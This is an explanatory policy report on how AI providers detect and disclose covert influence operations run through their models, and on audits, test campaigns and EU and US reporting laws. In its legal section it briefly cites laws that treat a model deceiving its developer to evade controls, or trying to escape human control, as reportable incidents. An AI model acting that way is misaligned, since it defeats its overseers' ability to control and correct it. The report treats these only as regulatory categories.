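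The redundancy argument is partly right, because analysts at both bodies can still read a provider's findings and the FBI can still investigate crimes. But the closures removed the obvious recipient for those findings, along with staff whose job was to pass information on. The center's duties are fragmented across offices, according to the Brennan Center. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening.

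In 2024, CISA ran an election war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials. The day before the 2026 midterms, the *New York Times* reported that the agency would be largely absent (quoted in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* that states have started building their own networks. A provider with a lead about congressional races may therefore have to contact many state offices instead of the one or two it once needed.

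The free-speech objection mainly concerns officials who pressure platforms to remove lawful posts. When a provider reports its own findings to the government, the risk is instead that the government could learn what innocent users wrote. The provider should share its findings about the operation but withhold bulk prompts unless the law compels it to provide them.

Europe has kept its specialised bodies and added to them. France created VIGINUM in 2021, and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, has run an alert system for member states since 2019. In June 2025, the two bodies and the British Foreign Office jointly published research on the network behind "Stop News". That November, the European Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to connect national efforts. In Britain, the National Security Online Information Team, part of the science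 and technology department, was monitoring online disinformation in 2025 and could refer posts to platforms.

These bodies don't cover every case. VIGINUM's remit is foreign interference, so a French agency like LKM might fall outside it if its clients were also French. A European office also doesn't replace an American one for a campaign aimed at voters in Ohio. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI shared both of its October 2026 cases with "the relevant authorities". Naming the agencies would let legislators ask what those agencies did with the information.

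### A checklist for a usable report

A threat report should cover eight things, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish most of them. The table compares OpenAI's Burke Institute case with Anthropic's LKM case.

| Item | OpenAI: Burke Institute | Anthropic: LKM Company |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Website dates from February 2025; no date for the ban | Websites date from mid-2025; ban between December 2025 and August 2026 |
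| Number of accounts | "A cluster" | One Claude account, about 70 sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts |
| How found | Through AI-generated social media posts | Investigations "in the region", without saying which |
| Evidence for attribution | Prompts in Russian, VPNs, attempts to hide Russian origins | A hosting identifier links the sites to the Claude account; no explanation of the link to LKM |
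| Reach | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers; low Category Three | 8,913 articles, little engagement; Category Two |
| Indicators | The institute's name and two of a dozen Telegram channels | A sample of sites and X accounts, plus the hosting identifier |
| Who was told | No statement; Meta, according to Brandt | Unnamed industry partners |
| What is unknown | How people in Israel were connected to the operation | Who the clients were |

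OpenAI explains its evidence clearly but gives other investigators little to work with. It omits the number of accounts, so a reader can't tell whether two freelancers or a whole office ran the campaign. It also omits the ban date, so outsiders can't check whether the operation's social media accounts fell silent within days of the ban, which would be independent evidence that OpenAI found the right people.

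Anthropic does much better on indicators, but its main omission is more serious because it accuses a named business, LKM, without publishing what connects LKM to the account. The link might be a billing record that Anthropic can't publish for privacy reasons. It could still have told readers what kind of evidence it had, such as "payment records" or "company documents in the prompts", which would have given LKM something specific to answer.

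## How outsiders can check a provider's report

Anyone can check parts of a threat report by looking up a domain, counting a channel's followers, or calling a professor to ask whether she works with the institute that lists her as an expert. Outsiders can't check what an operator typed into ChatGPT, because only OpenAI has the conversation. Nobody, including OpenAI, has measured how many operations its investigators missed.

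OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Burke Institute illustrates the difference well because many others examined the same operation afterwards. Journalists from several countries phoned the supposed experts and read leaked Russian files. Meta described its own investigation in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

| Claim or question | Who can check it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The website copied articles and listed experts who had no part in it | Anyone | Confirmed repeatedly |
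| Few people saw the social media posts | Anyone, from public counts | Meta's figures agree |
| The operators were in Russia | OpenAI and other companies, each from its own account data | Meta found its own links to Russia |
| ChatGPT wrote the posts but not the website's articles | Only OpenAI | Unchecked |
| How many similar operations did OpenAI miss? | No one, with the data now available | Unknown |

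### What others found out about the Burke Institute

The claim that the institute's list of experts was false was the easiest to test. For the *Fortune* article *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reached Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University. The institute's website listed her as an expert and carried a real article of hers, but she said she had no association with it. The list also included Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, who had both died before the institute existed. *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026) reports that another listed expert, Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, had "no idea what this is about". The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) reports that the United Nations, UNESCO, the World Bank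 and a Swedish peace research institute all denied being partners.

These denials are strong evidence, since people know who they work with and none of them relied on OpenAI for the answer. They prove that the institute deceived its readers, but not that Russians ran it.

The website itself was harder to check. Quiroz-Gutierrez searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025, although OpenAI had dated the earliest articles in its sample to September. The archive may have missed a few weeks, or the operators may have backdated articles to make the institute look older.

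The evidence also changed after OpenAI published. Someone corrected the byline on a copied article about migration, replacing an Australian food scientist with one of the real authors. In October, within hours of an investigation by The Insider, the whole site became a parody catalogue of boxer shorts. Testing OpenAI's finding that 34 of 36 sampled articles came from elsewhere now requires archived copies. OpenAI showed two of the 34 and didn't list the rest. A provider that relies on a public website should save a copy and publish the list of pages it examined.

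OpenAI based its claim that the operators were in Russia on their Russian prompts and use of VPNs, which no outsider can see. Meta investigated only because OpenAI had shared information with it. It removed 24 accounts and pages that had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it in Guatemalan quetzales, and found links to people in Russia. Because Meta reached its conclusion from its own records, the Russian origin is much more credible than it would be on OpenAI's word alone.

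Meta also filled a gap in OpenAI's case. OpenAI had shown that people in Russia promoted the institute, but said it couldn't determine how they were related to it. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute "strongly rejects" the allegations and argued that other people's use of its work didn't prove cooperation or funding. This was a reasonable answer to OpenAI's evidence on that point, but it didn't explain the dead experts. Meta then stated that the operators had created the institute themselves.

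Journalists tried to identify the Russians involved. In May 2026, three months before OpenAI published its report, *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos* (Blau, 2026) described leaked documents in which Russian officials considered setting up a fake think tank in Haifa. This is the most independent evidence, because it came from neither company and predates both reports.

Later investigations tied the institute to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm known for "Doppelgänger", a long-running campaign that imitates real news sites. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) used the agency's leaked files to show that the firm had targeted Israel since at least early 2023. The news outlets VSquare, Delfi Estonia and Shomrim jointly found a budget of about $80,000 for the project's first six months, plus three million roubles a month for content,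 opinion leaders and accommodation. One person who had promoted the institute in the Israeli media admitted taking cash for it, then tried to withdraw the admission.

The link to this firm is plausible but less certain than the Russian origin. The institute gave its location as Tel Aviv, not Haifa. Meta has tracked the Social Design Agency since 2022 and described several of its campaigns in the same report, but it listed the Burke network separately and named no organisation behind it. The case against the firm therefore depends on leaked files and reporting, not on either company's account data.

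Outside checks also cast doubt on the operation's low rating for reach. About 200 accounts followed its Facebook pages and about 200 its Instagram accounts, which fits OpenAI's "lower end" of Category Three. But Šlerka reports that the institute's sovereignty index and several of its studies had appeared in reputable media and academic texts. If mainstream outlets carried the material, Nimmo's definitions would put the operation in Category Four. A fake think tank seeks citations more than followers, so an investigator who counts only followers will probably underrate its reach.

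Much of the press coverage only retold what OpenAI had published, sometimes wrongly, so it neither checked the findings nor added evidence for them. The Insider wrote that the operators had used ChatGPT to create the institute's published material, although OpenAI had said that its models didn't produce the website's articles. Quiroz-Gutierrez described all 34 copied articles as misattributed, whereas OpenAI had said this of only some.

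### When the company has a stake

OpenAI's June 2026 report needs outside checking more than the Burke report does, because in it OpenAI accused people on the other side of a dispute in which the company had a lot of money at stake. In the campaign OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", operators used ChatGPT to write posts claiming that AI data centres raise Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI needs such data centres. The Information has reported on a campus in Texas for OpenAI and Oracle, part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme.

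If OpenAI described the campaign accurately, the evidence that it was covert is fairly good. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They also asked for comic strips about a power grid's capacity auction, in which the grid operator pays suppliers to have electricity available, and based them on real reporting by a regional newspaper. They uploaded a work report about making Facebook personas seem trustworthy, keeping backup accounts and hiding coordination. Ordinary campaigners against a data centre would not need to do most of this.

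Nobody outside OpenAI can test its view that the users probably worked for a contractor of Chinese provincial governments, because OpenAI didn't name the contractor or explain how it had identified the clients.

A second set of accounts, "Tech and Tariffs", created a more awkward conflict of interest. OpenAI connected it to accounts on X that claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false", and they probably were, but OpenAI was the company being accused, and only it has the records to show whether its users' data leaked.

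None of the accounts that complained about ChatGPT data appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to its banned users through public behaviour, such as reposting the same material and quoting one unrelated tweet within a few hours. A researcher could normally repeat this analysis, but OpenAI published screenshots without a list of account names, and X has suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet. The suspensions support the view that the accounts were fake, but they are not evidence of who was in China.

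Both campaigns reached very few people. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts and gave a rating of Category One. It's not clear which campaign the rating covers. It appears at the end of OpenAI's account of "Tech and Tariffs", and OpenAI said the data-centre posts had appeared on multiple platforms, which would put that campaign in Category Two. If the rating covers only "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI never rated the data-centre campaign, which got the most attention.

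In PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, Joshua Wolens asked whether the operation mattered, noting that the operators had drawn on legitimate reporting and achieved almost nothing. He also warned that politicians who favour data centres were already blaming foreign interference for opposition to AI, and that such reports would help them whatever the findings were. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) said that OpenAI was echoing recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry.

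The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused the party of working to divide Americans over data centres. OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that there were attempts to do this, but not the stronger claim that local opposition to data centres comes from China. The Chinese embassy in Washington answered none of the specific allegations in its comment to Reuters. It said that it hadn't read the report but opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to PC Gamer.

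OpenAI deserves some credit for candour, because it called the American debate legitimate and said the operation didn't appear to have shifted public opinion, even though this weakened its case. But in the same report it called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Those are policy arguments, and a report about posts on X that few people read would have been more convincing without them.

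A company with a stake in a dispute can still catch a real operation, so OpenAI's conflict of interest is not a reason to dismiss its evidence. The conflict matters more for what OpenAI chooses to publish. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have published a separate report if its investigators had found accounts posing as Americans to praise data centres. In cases that touch its business, a provider should disclose its interest, publish the account names and let someone without that interest read the prompts before the report comes out.

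### What each remedy would verify

The usual proposals for outside checking address different weaknesses, and a company could adopt several of them without anyone learning how much it misses.

| Remedy | What it would verify | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published indicators | The accounts and websites exist, act together and have the stated reach | Whether the provider's model wrote the material |
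| Researcher access to case data | The prompts support the published story | Cases that the provider doesn't share |
| Confirmation by a second company | Origin and links, from separate records | Whether it would have found the operation without a tip |
| An audit | Case counts, procedures and decisions not to publish | Missed operations, unless the auditor tests for them |
| Embedded assessors | Decisions as staff make them | Anything outside the agreed scope |

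Publishing **indicators** is the easiest way for a provider to help outsiders check its report. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Security researchers complained that it published too few indicators, so other potential victims couldn't search their own systems for the same attackers. Anthropic published much fuller lists of indicators for its influence cases in 2026.

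A platform can also publish details that a provider leaves out. Meta put its indicators for the Burke network on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, so researchers can now look up more of that operation from Meta's list than from OpenAI's report. But even a complete list can't show that a banned ChatGPT user wrote a particular post.

**Researcher access** would deal with that. In June 2024 Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that AI companies should share data on the influence operations they find with independent researchers. Twitter and Meta had shown in 2022 that this could work, when they gave Stanford and Graphika data on pro-American fake accounts and the two research groups published their own analysis. Meta later linked the accounts to people associated with the American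 military. Independent researchers are particularly useful when a company might hesitate to accuse its own government.

The proposal seems to have had little effect. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish archives of operators' prompts, and the Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024. The closest thing to what was proposed is the outside research with Anthropic's Insights tool, but that research excludes individual users, so it can't confirm an attribution.

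A provider could invite two or three vetted researchers to its premises to read the prompts behind a case, with unrelated users' details removed. The researchers would then publish a page on whether they agree with the provider's findings. This would have helped outsiders assess the link that Anthropic drew, without explanation, between LKM Company and the account. It wouldn't solve the problem of selection, because the provider would still decide which files the researchers see.

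**A second company** can use its own account records to check facts that researchers can't. But its check is less independent if it shares the first company's interests. Meta was a fairly independent source on the Burke Institute. Meta and Anthropic would both be poor judges of OpenAI's evidence on data centres, because all three companies depend on data centres.

### Audits and embedded assessors

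An auditor could see the cases a provider decided not to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors use non-public information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. They include intentional misuse among the risks an audit should cover. Their example is cyberattacks, but the same approach could apply to influence operations.

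They also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the next level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. An audit at the lowest level would therefore do little to confirm a statement such as "we withheld three cases this year" if the auditor had simply accepted the company's list of cases.

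Auditors can check for unreported cases by choosing which case files to read. If a company had left one in ten of its confirmed cases out of its report for commercial reasons, an auditor who opened 20 confirmed case files at random would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the omitted cases. This only works if the auditor draws the sample from the investigators' full case system, including closed cases.

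An auditor paid by the provider it audits has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues recommend rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest too. Audits also go out of date. One that ended in March offers little reassurance about an election in November, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring alongside periodic reviews.

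Embedded assessors come closer to continuous monitoring. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

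Neither arrangement appears to cover the detection of influence operations, so neither announcement is evidence that someone independent now checks the threat reports. METR's first assessment under its new access, published in November, was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. OpenAI's four assessors specialise in what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally, which is very different from tracing a marketing firm through 29 accounts.

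Extending the existing access would be easier than creating new access, because the companies have already worked out how outsiders can see confidential material and publish what they find. They would need to add assessors who have investigated influence operations and decide which users' conversations the assessors may read. It would be most useful to have an assessor present when managers decide whether to publish a case about a government that is also a customer.

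### Planting test campaigns

None of this shows how many operations a provider misses, because even an auditor who reads every case file sees only what the investigators found. One way to measure the detection rate is to place fake operations on the service and count how many the investigators catch. Inspectors test airport security in much the same way, which reveals failures that a count of confiscated items would not. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

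A few senior people at the provider would authorise the test and keep it secret from the investigators. The testers would open accounts, pay for API access, invent personas and request batches of posts over several weeks, copying methods from published cases. Some testers would carefully use a single account, and others would use thirty. They would not publish the posts on real social networks, because that would deceive people.

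Suppose the testers run 20 campaigns and the provider finds eight. Its detection rate for campaigns like these is about 40%, but with so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. A provider therefore shouldn't boast about small year-to-year improvements.

The testers should also run accounts that imitate honest users whose activity can look like an influence operation, such as translators and campaign staff. If the provider bans these accounts as well, its high detection rate comes from banning too many people.

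Two problems make the results hard to interpret. The test will underrate a provider that gets many of its leads from outside, because the posts never appear in public and no journalist or platform can send a tip about them. The result also depends on how well the testers imitate operators who haven't been caught. If they copy only published cases, they'll measure how well the provider recognises old methods.

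Testers also need written permission, because without it they would be breaking the provider's rules and might lose their accounts or face legal action. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" to protect good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow good practice.

### Comparing two lists

Outsiders can also estimate the total from real operations, the way biologists count fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

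Here the provider's list of n1 operations is the first catch. Outside investigators compile their own list of n2 operations that used the provider's models, and m operations appear on both lists. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all N operations, the provider should have found the same share of that list as of the total.

m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, the provider has found 40 operations, the outsiders have found 30, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 6 = 200, so the provider has found about 20% of the operations and missed about 160.

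This estimate is rough because the overlap is only six. The plausible range for the detection rate is about 8% to 39%, which puts the total between roughly 100 and 520. A standard correction for small samples, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, gives a total of 181. Even a rough estimate would be far more informative than the count of 40 alone.

The method requires the two lists to be independent, and they aren't if the outsiders send the provider tips. Suppose there are 200 operations, and the outsiders tell the provider about ten it had missed. The provider confirms all ten and adds them to its list.

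| Illustrative case | Provider's list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimated total | Apparent detection rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Outsiders tip off the provider about ten | 50 | 30 | 16 | 94 | 53% | 25% |
| Provider tips off the outsiders about ten | 40 | 40 | 16 | 100 | 40% | 20% |

Tips sent to the provider helped it learn of 50 operations instead of 40, but they also raised its apparent detection rate from 20% to 53%, more than twice the true figure. When the tips go the other way, the provider finds nothing new, yet its apparent rate still doubles. Companies should keep sharing tips but record how they first learned of each operation, so that an analyst can remove the cases that came from the other list.

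Careless operations also make the estimated total too small. Someone who floods X with identical posts is easy to find and will probably appear on both lists, while a careful operator appears on neither, so the lists overlap too much. The total can instead come out too large if the provider concentrates on China and the outsiders on Russia. Their lists will then hardly overlap, even if both are thorough, and the provider will look worse than it is.

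Nobody can do this calculation with the published reports. Meta found some use of generative AI in every network it disrupted and described in August 2026, but it doesn't say which company's model most of them used. A list for measuring OpenAI should include only operations that used ChatGPT. Meta credits OpenAI in only one of its nine separate case studies, the Burke Institute, and that case can't count towards the overlap because it came from a tip.

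An auditor could test how well a provider detects influence operations by using a list of operations that platforms and researchers found without the provider's help. The auditor would search the provider's records to see which of these operations had used its models, then check how many of those the provider had already found on its own. The search would have to happen soon after the outsiders find each operation, because the provider may delete API prompts after 30 days. Without the prompts, the auditor might wrongly conclude that an operation had not used the provider's models.

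### When silence would count as evidence

An election may have been targeted even if no provider reported an operation. The absence of a report is stronger evidence that the election was clean if the provider was likely to find an operation and publish it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that someone will use a provider's model for a covert campaign before Kenya's 2027 election. The provider then publishes nothing about Kenya. Let p be the reader's starting estimate, d the detection rate and q the share of found cases that the provider publishes. The chance that there was a campaign anyway is

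p(1 − dq) / (1 − pdq)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a covert campaign used a provider's model, and the provider's report mentions no such campaign. If the provider detects 20% of such campaigns and publishes half of those it detects, the chance falls only to 47%. If it detects 90% and publishes them all, the chance falls to 9%.

A provider's silence about a country could count as evidence only if the provider published several things that the threat reports now leave out. Readers need to know the exact period that its investigators examined, which may be very different from the publication date. They also need to know which languages and products the search covered, since a search of the app in English would miss a campaign that used the API in Swahili. The provider should also give its detection rate from tests in those languages and the number of confirmed cases about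 the country that it withheld. If publishing a figure for one country would expose an investigation, the provider could give the figure to an auditor and publish it later.

With all of that, the provider could reasonably say that it had searched its own service for campaigns aimed at Kenyan voters and would probably have found one if there had been one. The statement would not cover an operator who used another company's model.

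## What the law already requires

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States clearly requires a model provider to report an ordinary covert influence operation to an authority, and none requires it to tell the public about a particular case. European law comes closest, because it requires the largest providers to assess the risk of manipulation and report some serious incidents. American state laws deal with mass casualties, billion-dollar losses and models that escape their developers' control. China has the broadest duty to report users, but that duty covers users who break Chinese law, and a Chinese government operation aimed at foreigners may not break it.

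A hypothetical case shows what each law covers. A state-run front organisation uses a commercial model to forge letters from a ministry, much as Dark Clark's operators said they had done in Peru. National newspapers in an EU country and in the United States report the letters as real. The forgery kills nobody and damages no infrastructure. The provider, a large American company whose models exceed every size threshold, finds and bans the accounts.

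### The AI Act's serious-incident duty

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI (European Union, 2024). These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

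The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* list four outcomes that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The forged letters could only fit the third, and there are two obstacles. One is that the definition of a serious incident refers to an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and a model that writes a letter on request hasn't malfunctioned. *AI Act Incident Notification* argues that applying the term to general-purpose models contradicts the definition. However, a recital of the EU AI Act describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals only guide interpretation, but this one suggests misuse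 can count.

The other obstacle, which is harder to overcome, is that somebody must have broken a law that protects fundamental rights, and misleading a newspaper doesn't usually do that. The most likely candidate is data protection law, because a letter in a real official's name attaches false statements to an identifiable person. But that law generally applies to an organisation outside the EU only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. It therefore might not cover a forger outside the EU, though it would cover a front organisation established in an EU country. It is more likely to apply to the UAE operation's files on members of the European Parliament than to the forgery, because profiling people is a way of monitoring them.

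Providers have had little official help with such questions. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but explicitly leaves out the Article 55 duty. Reporting the forgery would be the cautious choice, though a provider that didn't report it would have a reasonable defence.

The EU has written a more specific rule for another kind of misuse. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material if the systems lack adequate safeguards. Its recitals mention abuse detection and ways of following up and reporting misuse. Such a rule is easier to write partly because the output itself is usually enough to identify the abuse, whereas a ministry letter forged for an influence operation may look the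 same as one written for a novel.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only its safety chapter and Meta refused. Companies that didn't sign still have to comply with Article 55.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The term covers models that help someone deliberately distort what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person. The targets can be whole populations or a few people who make important decisions. The port campaign described earlier and the forged letters would both fit that definition well.

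But the Code mostly treats manipulation as a capability a model might have. Before release, signatories test each model's abilities and decide whether the risk is acceptable. These tests can show that a model writes persuasive forgeries, but not that a front organisation is using it to write them.

After release, signatories must monitor how their models affect the world, to find out whether each model's overall risk is still acceptable. They choose their own methods. The Code's examples include watching social media for patterns of use and collecting information about breaches of the provider's rules. A signatory that never investigated influence operations would have trouble defending its monitoring, but the Code sets no minimum number of investigators or searches.

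A provider could also argue that most influence work isn't a systemic risk. The AI Act limits that term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Operators mainly use models to draft, translate and write to their managers, which older and smaller models can do too. The chairs who drafted the chapter wanted the Commission to confirm this narrow reading. They expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

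The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights law. There is no separate deadline for manipulation, so the forgery would have to qualify as an infringement of fundamental-rights law. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

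If the provider did report the forgery, the AI Office would learn more than the public usually does from a threat report. The provider would have to describe the harm, the chain of events and its response, and later add the inputs behind the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. The Commission published a template for such reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Providers must keep their documentation for at least five years, which would preserve evidence that might otherwise be deleted from an API log after 30 days. These rules do not make the incident report public. Signatories publish only summaries of their safety frameworks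 and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections and public security. Article 34 of the DSA requires the assessment to consider "inauthentic use", a term that comes closer to describing covert influence operations than anything in the AI Act.

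It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it covers the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many people chat with the model without searching the web. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. Whether the rules cover most of the published influence cases depends on that argument, because operators don't need web search to draft and translate posts.

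Even if the DSA covers the chat function, it wouldn't require OpenAI to report the forgery, though the case would be evidence for the company's yearly risk assessment. Article 18 requires hosting services to report suspected crimes only if they threaten someone's life or safety. Article 8 forbids any general obligation on the services it covers to monitor users' information or look for illegal activity, so the EU couldn't easily order a search engine or platform to screen everything for propaganda.

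The public would eventually see a version of the risk assessment. The first large platforms, which the Commission designated in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. On the same schedule, OpenAI's would appear in about spring 2028. The published version could discuss influence operations in general without describing any particular case.

The DSA's rules on data access may be more useful. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks and check whether a company's countermeasures work. Other researchers can get data publicly accessible on the service. A vetted researcher could ask for the prompts behind a published influence case, which would be the first legal route to evidence that only OpenAI holds. OpenAI could object on security or trade-secret grounds, and the prompts may contain personal data. A request for the records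 of one banned cluster would be more likely to succeed than one for everything that mentions an election.

The designation doesn't extend to Claude or any other company's chatbot.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as another firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), reported. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

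- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as through expert help with a biological weapon or through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The forged letters meet none of these conditions. The fourth kind of incident requires the model to deceive its developer, but here people use the model to deceive newspaper readers.

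Even if the forgery did qualify, the public wouldn't see the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's emergency office publishes only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed counted unauthorised use of a model as a "safety incident" only if it provided evidence of a greater risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. Neither that version nor the amended one would cover the forgery.

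### Bills before Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law of this kind. In August, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images. Several bills would go further, but any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about events including a model trying to evade human control,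 the theft of model weights, and dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons development or automated AI research. It also covers near misses in which only luck or a third party prevented serious harm.

Three of California's four kinds of incident require actual harm to people or property, but none of the bill's listed events does. The bill still leaves out the forgery, because none of those events involves people using a model to deceive the public. But it would let the Secretary of Commerce add other incidents related to serious harm to national security or public safety, which could include state-run influence operations. A report would then have to name any known or suspected "threat actor", and the department could share the report with the intelligence agencies and police.

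The bill would keep reports from the public by exempting them from freedom-of-information laws. The government also couldn't use a report to regulate the developer or penalise it for the underlying incident. It could still enforce the reporting duty, with fines of up to $2 million a day. These protections could make companies more candid, but outsiders would have no way to check what they had reported.

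Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out in July, introduced by Jay Obernolte (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill sets a 72-hour deadline and that three of its four incident triggers require no actual harm. Not requiring harm helps officials catch near-disasters, but the section-by-section summary describes the bill's coverage in terms of catastrophic risk, which forged letters don't pose.

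In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). This is the American proposal closest in spirit to a duty to inform the public. However, an earlier letter by the same four senators, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, focused on model and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's abilities and risks. A company could publish detailed cards without naming any operator it had banned.

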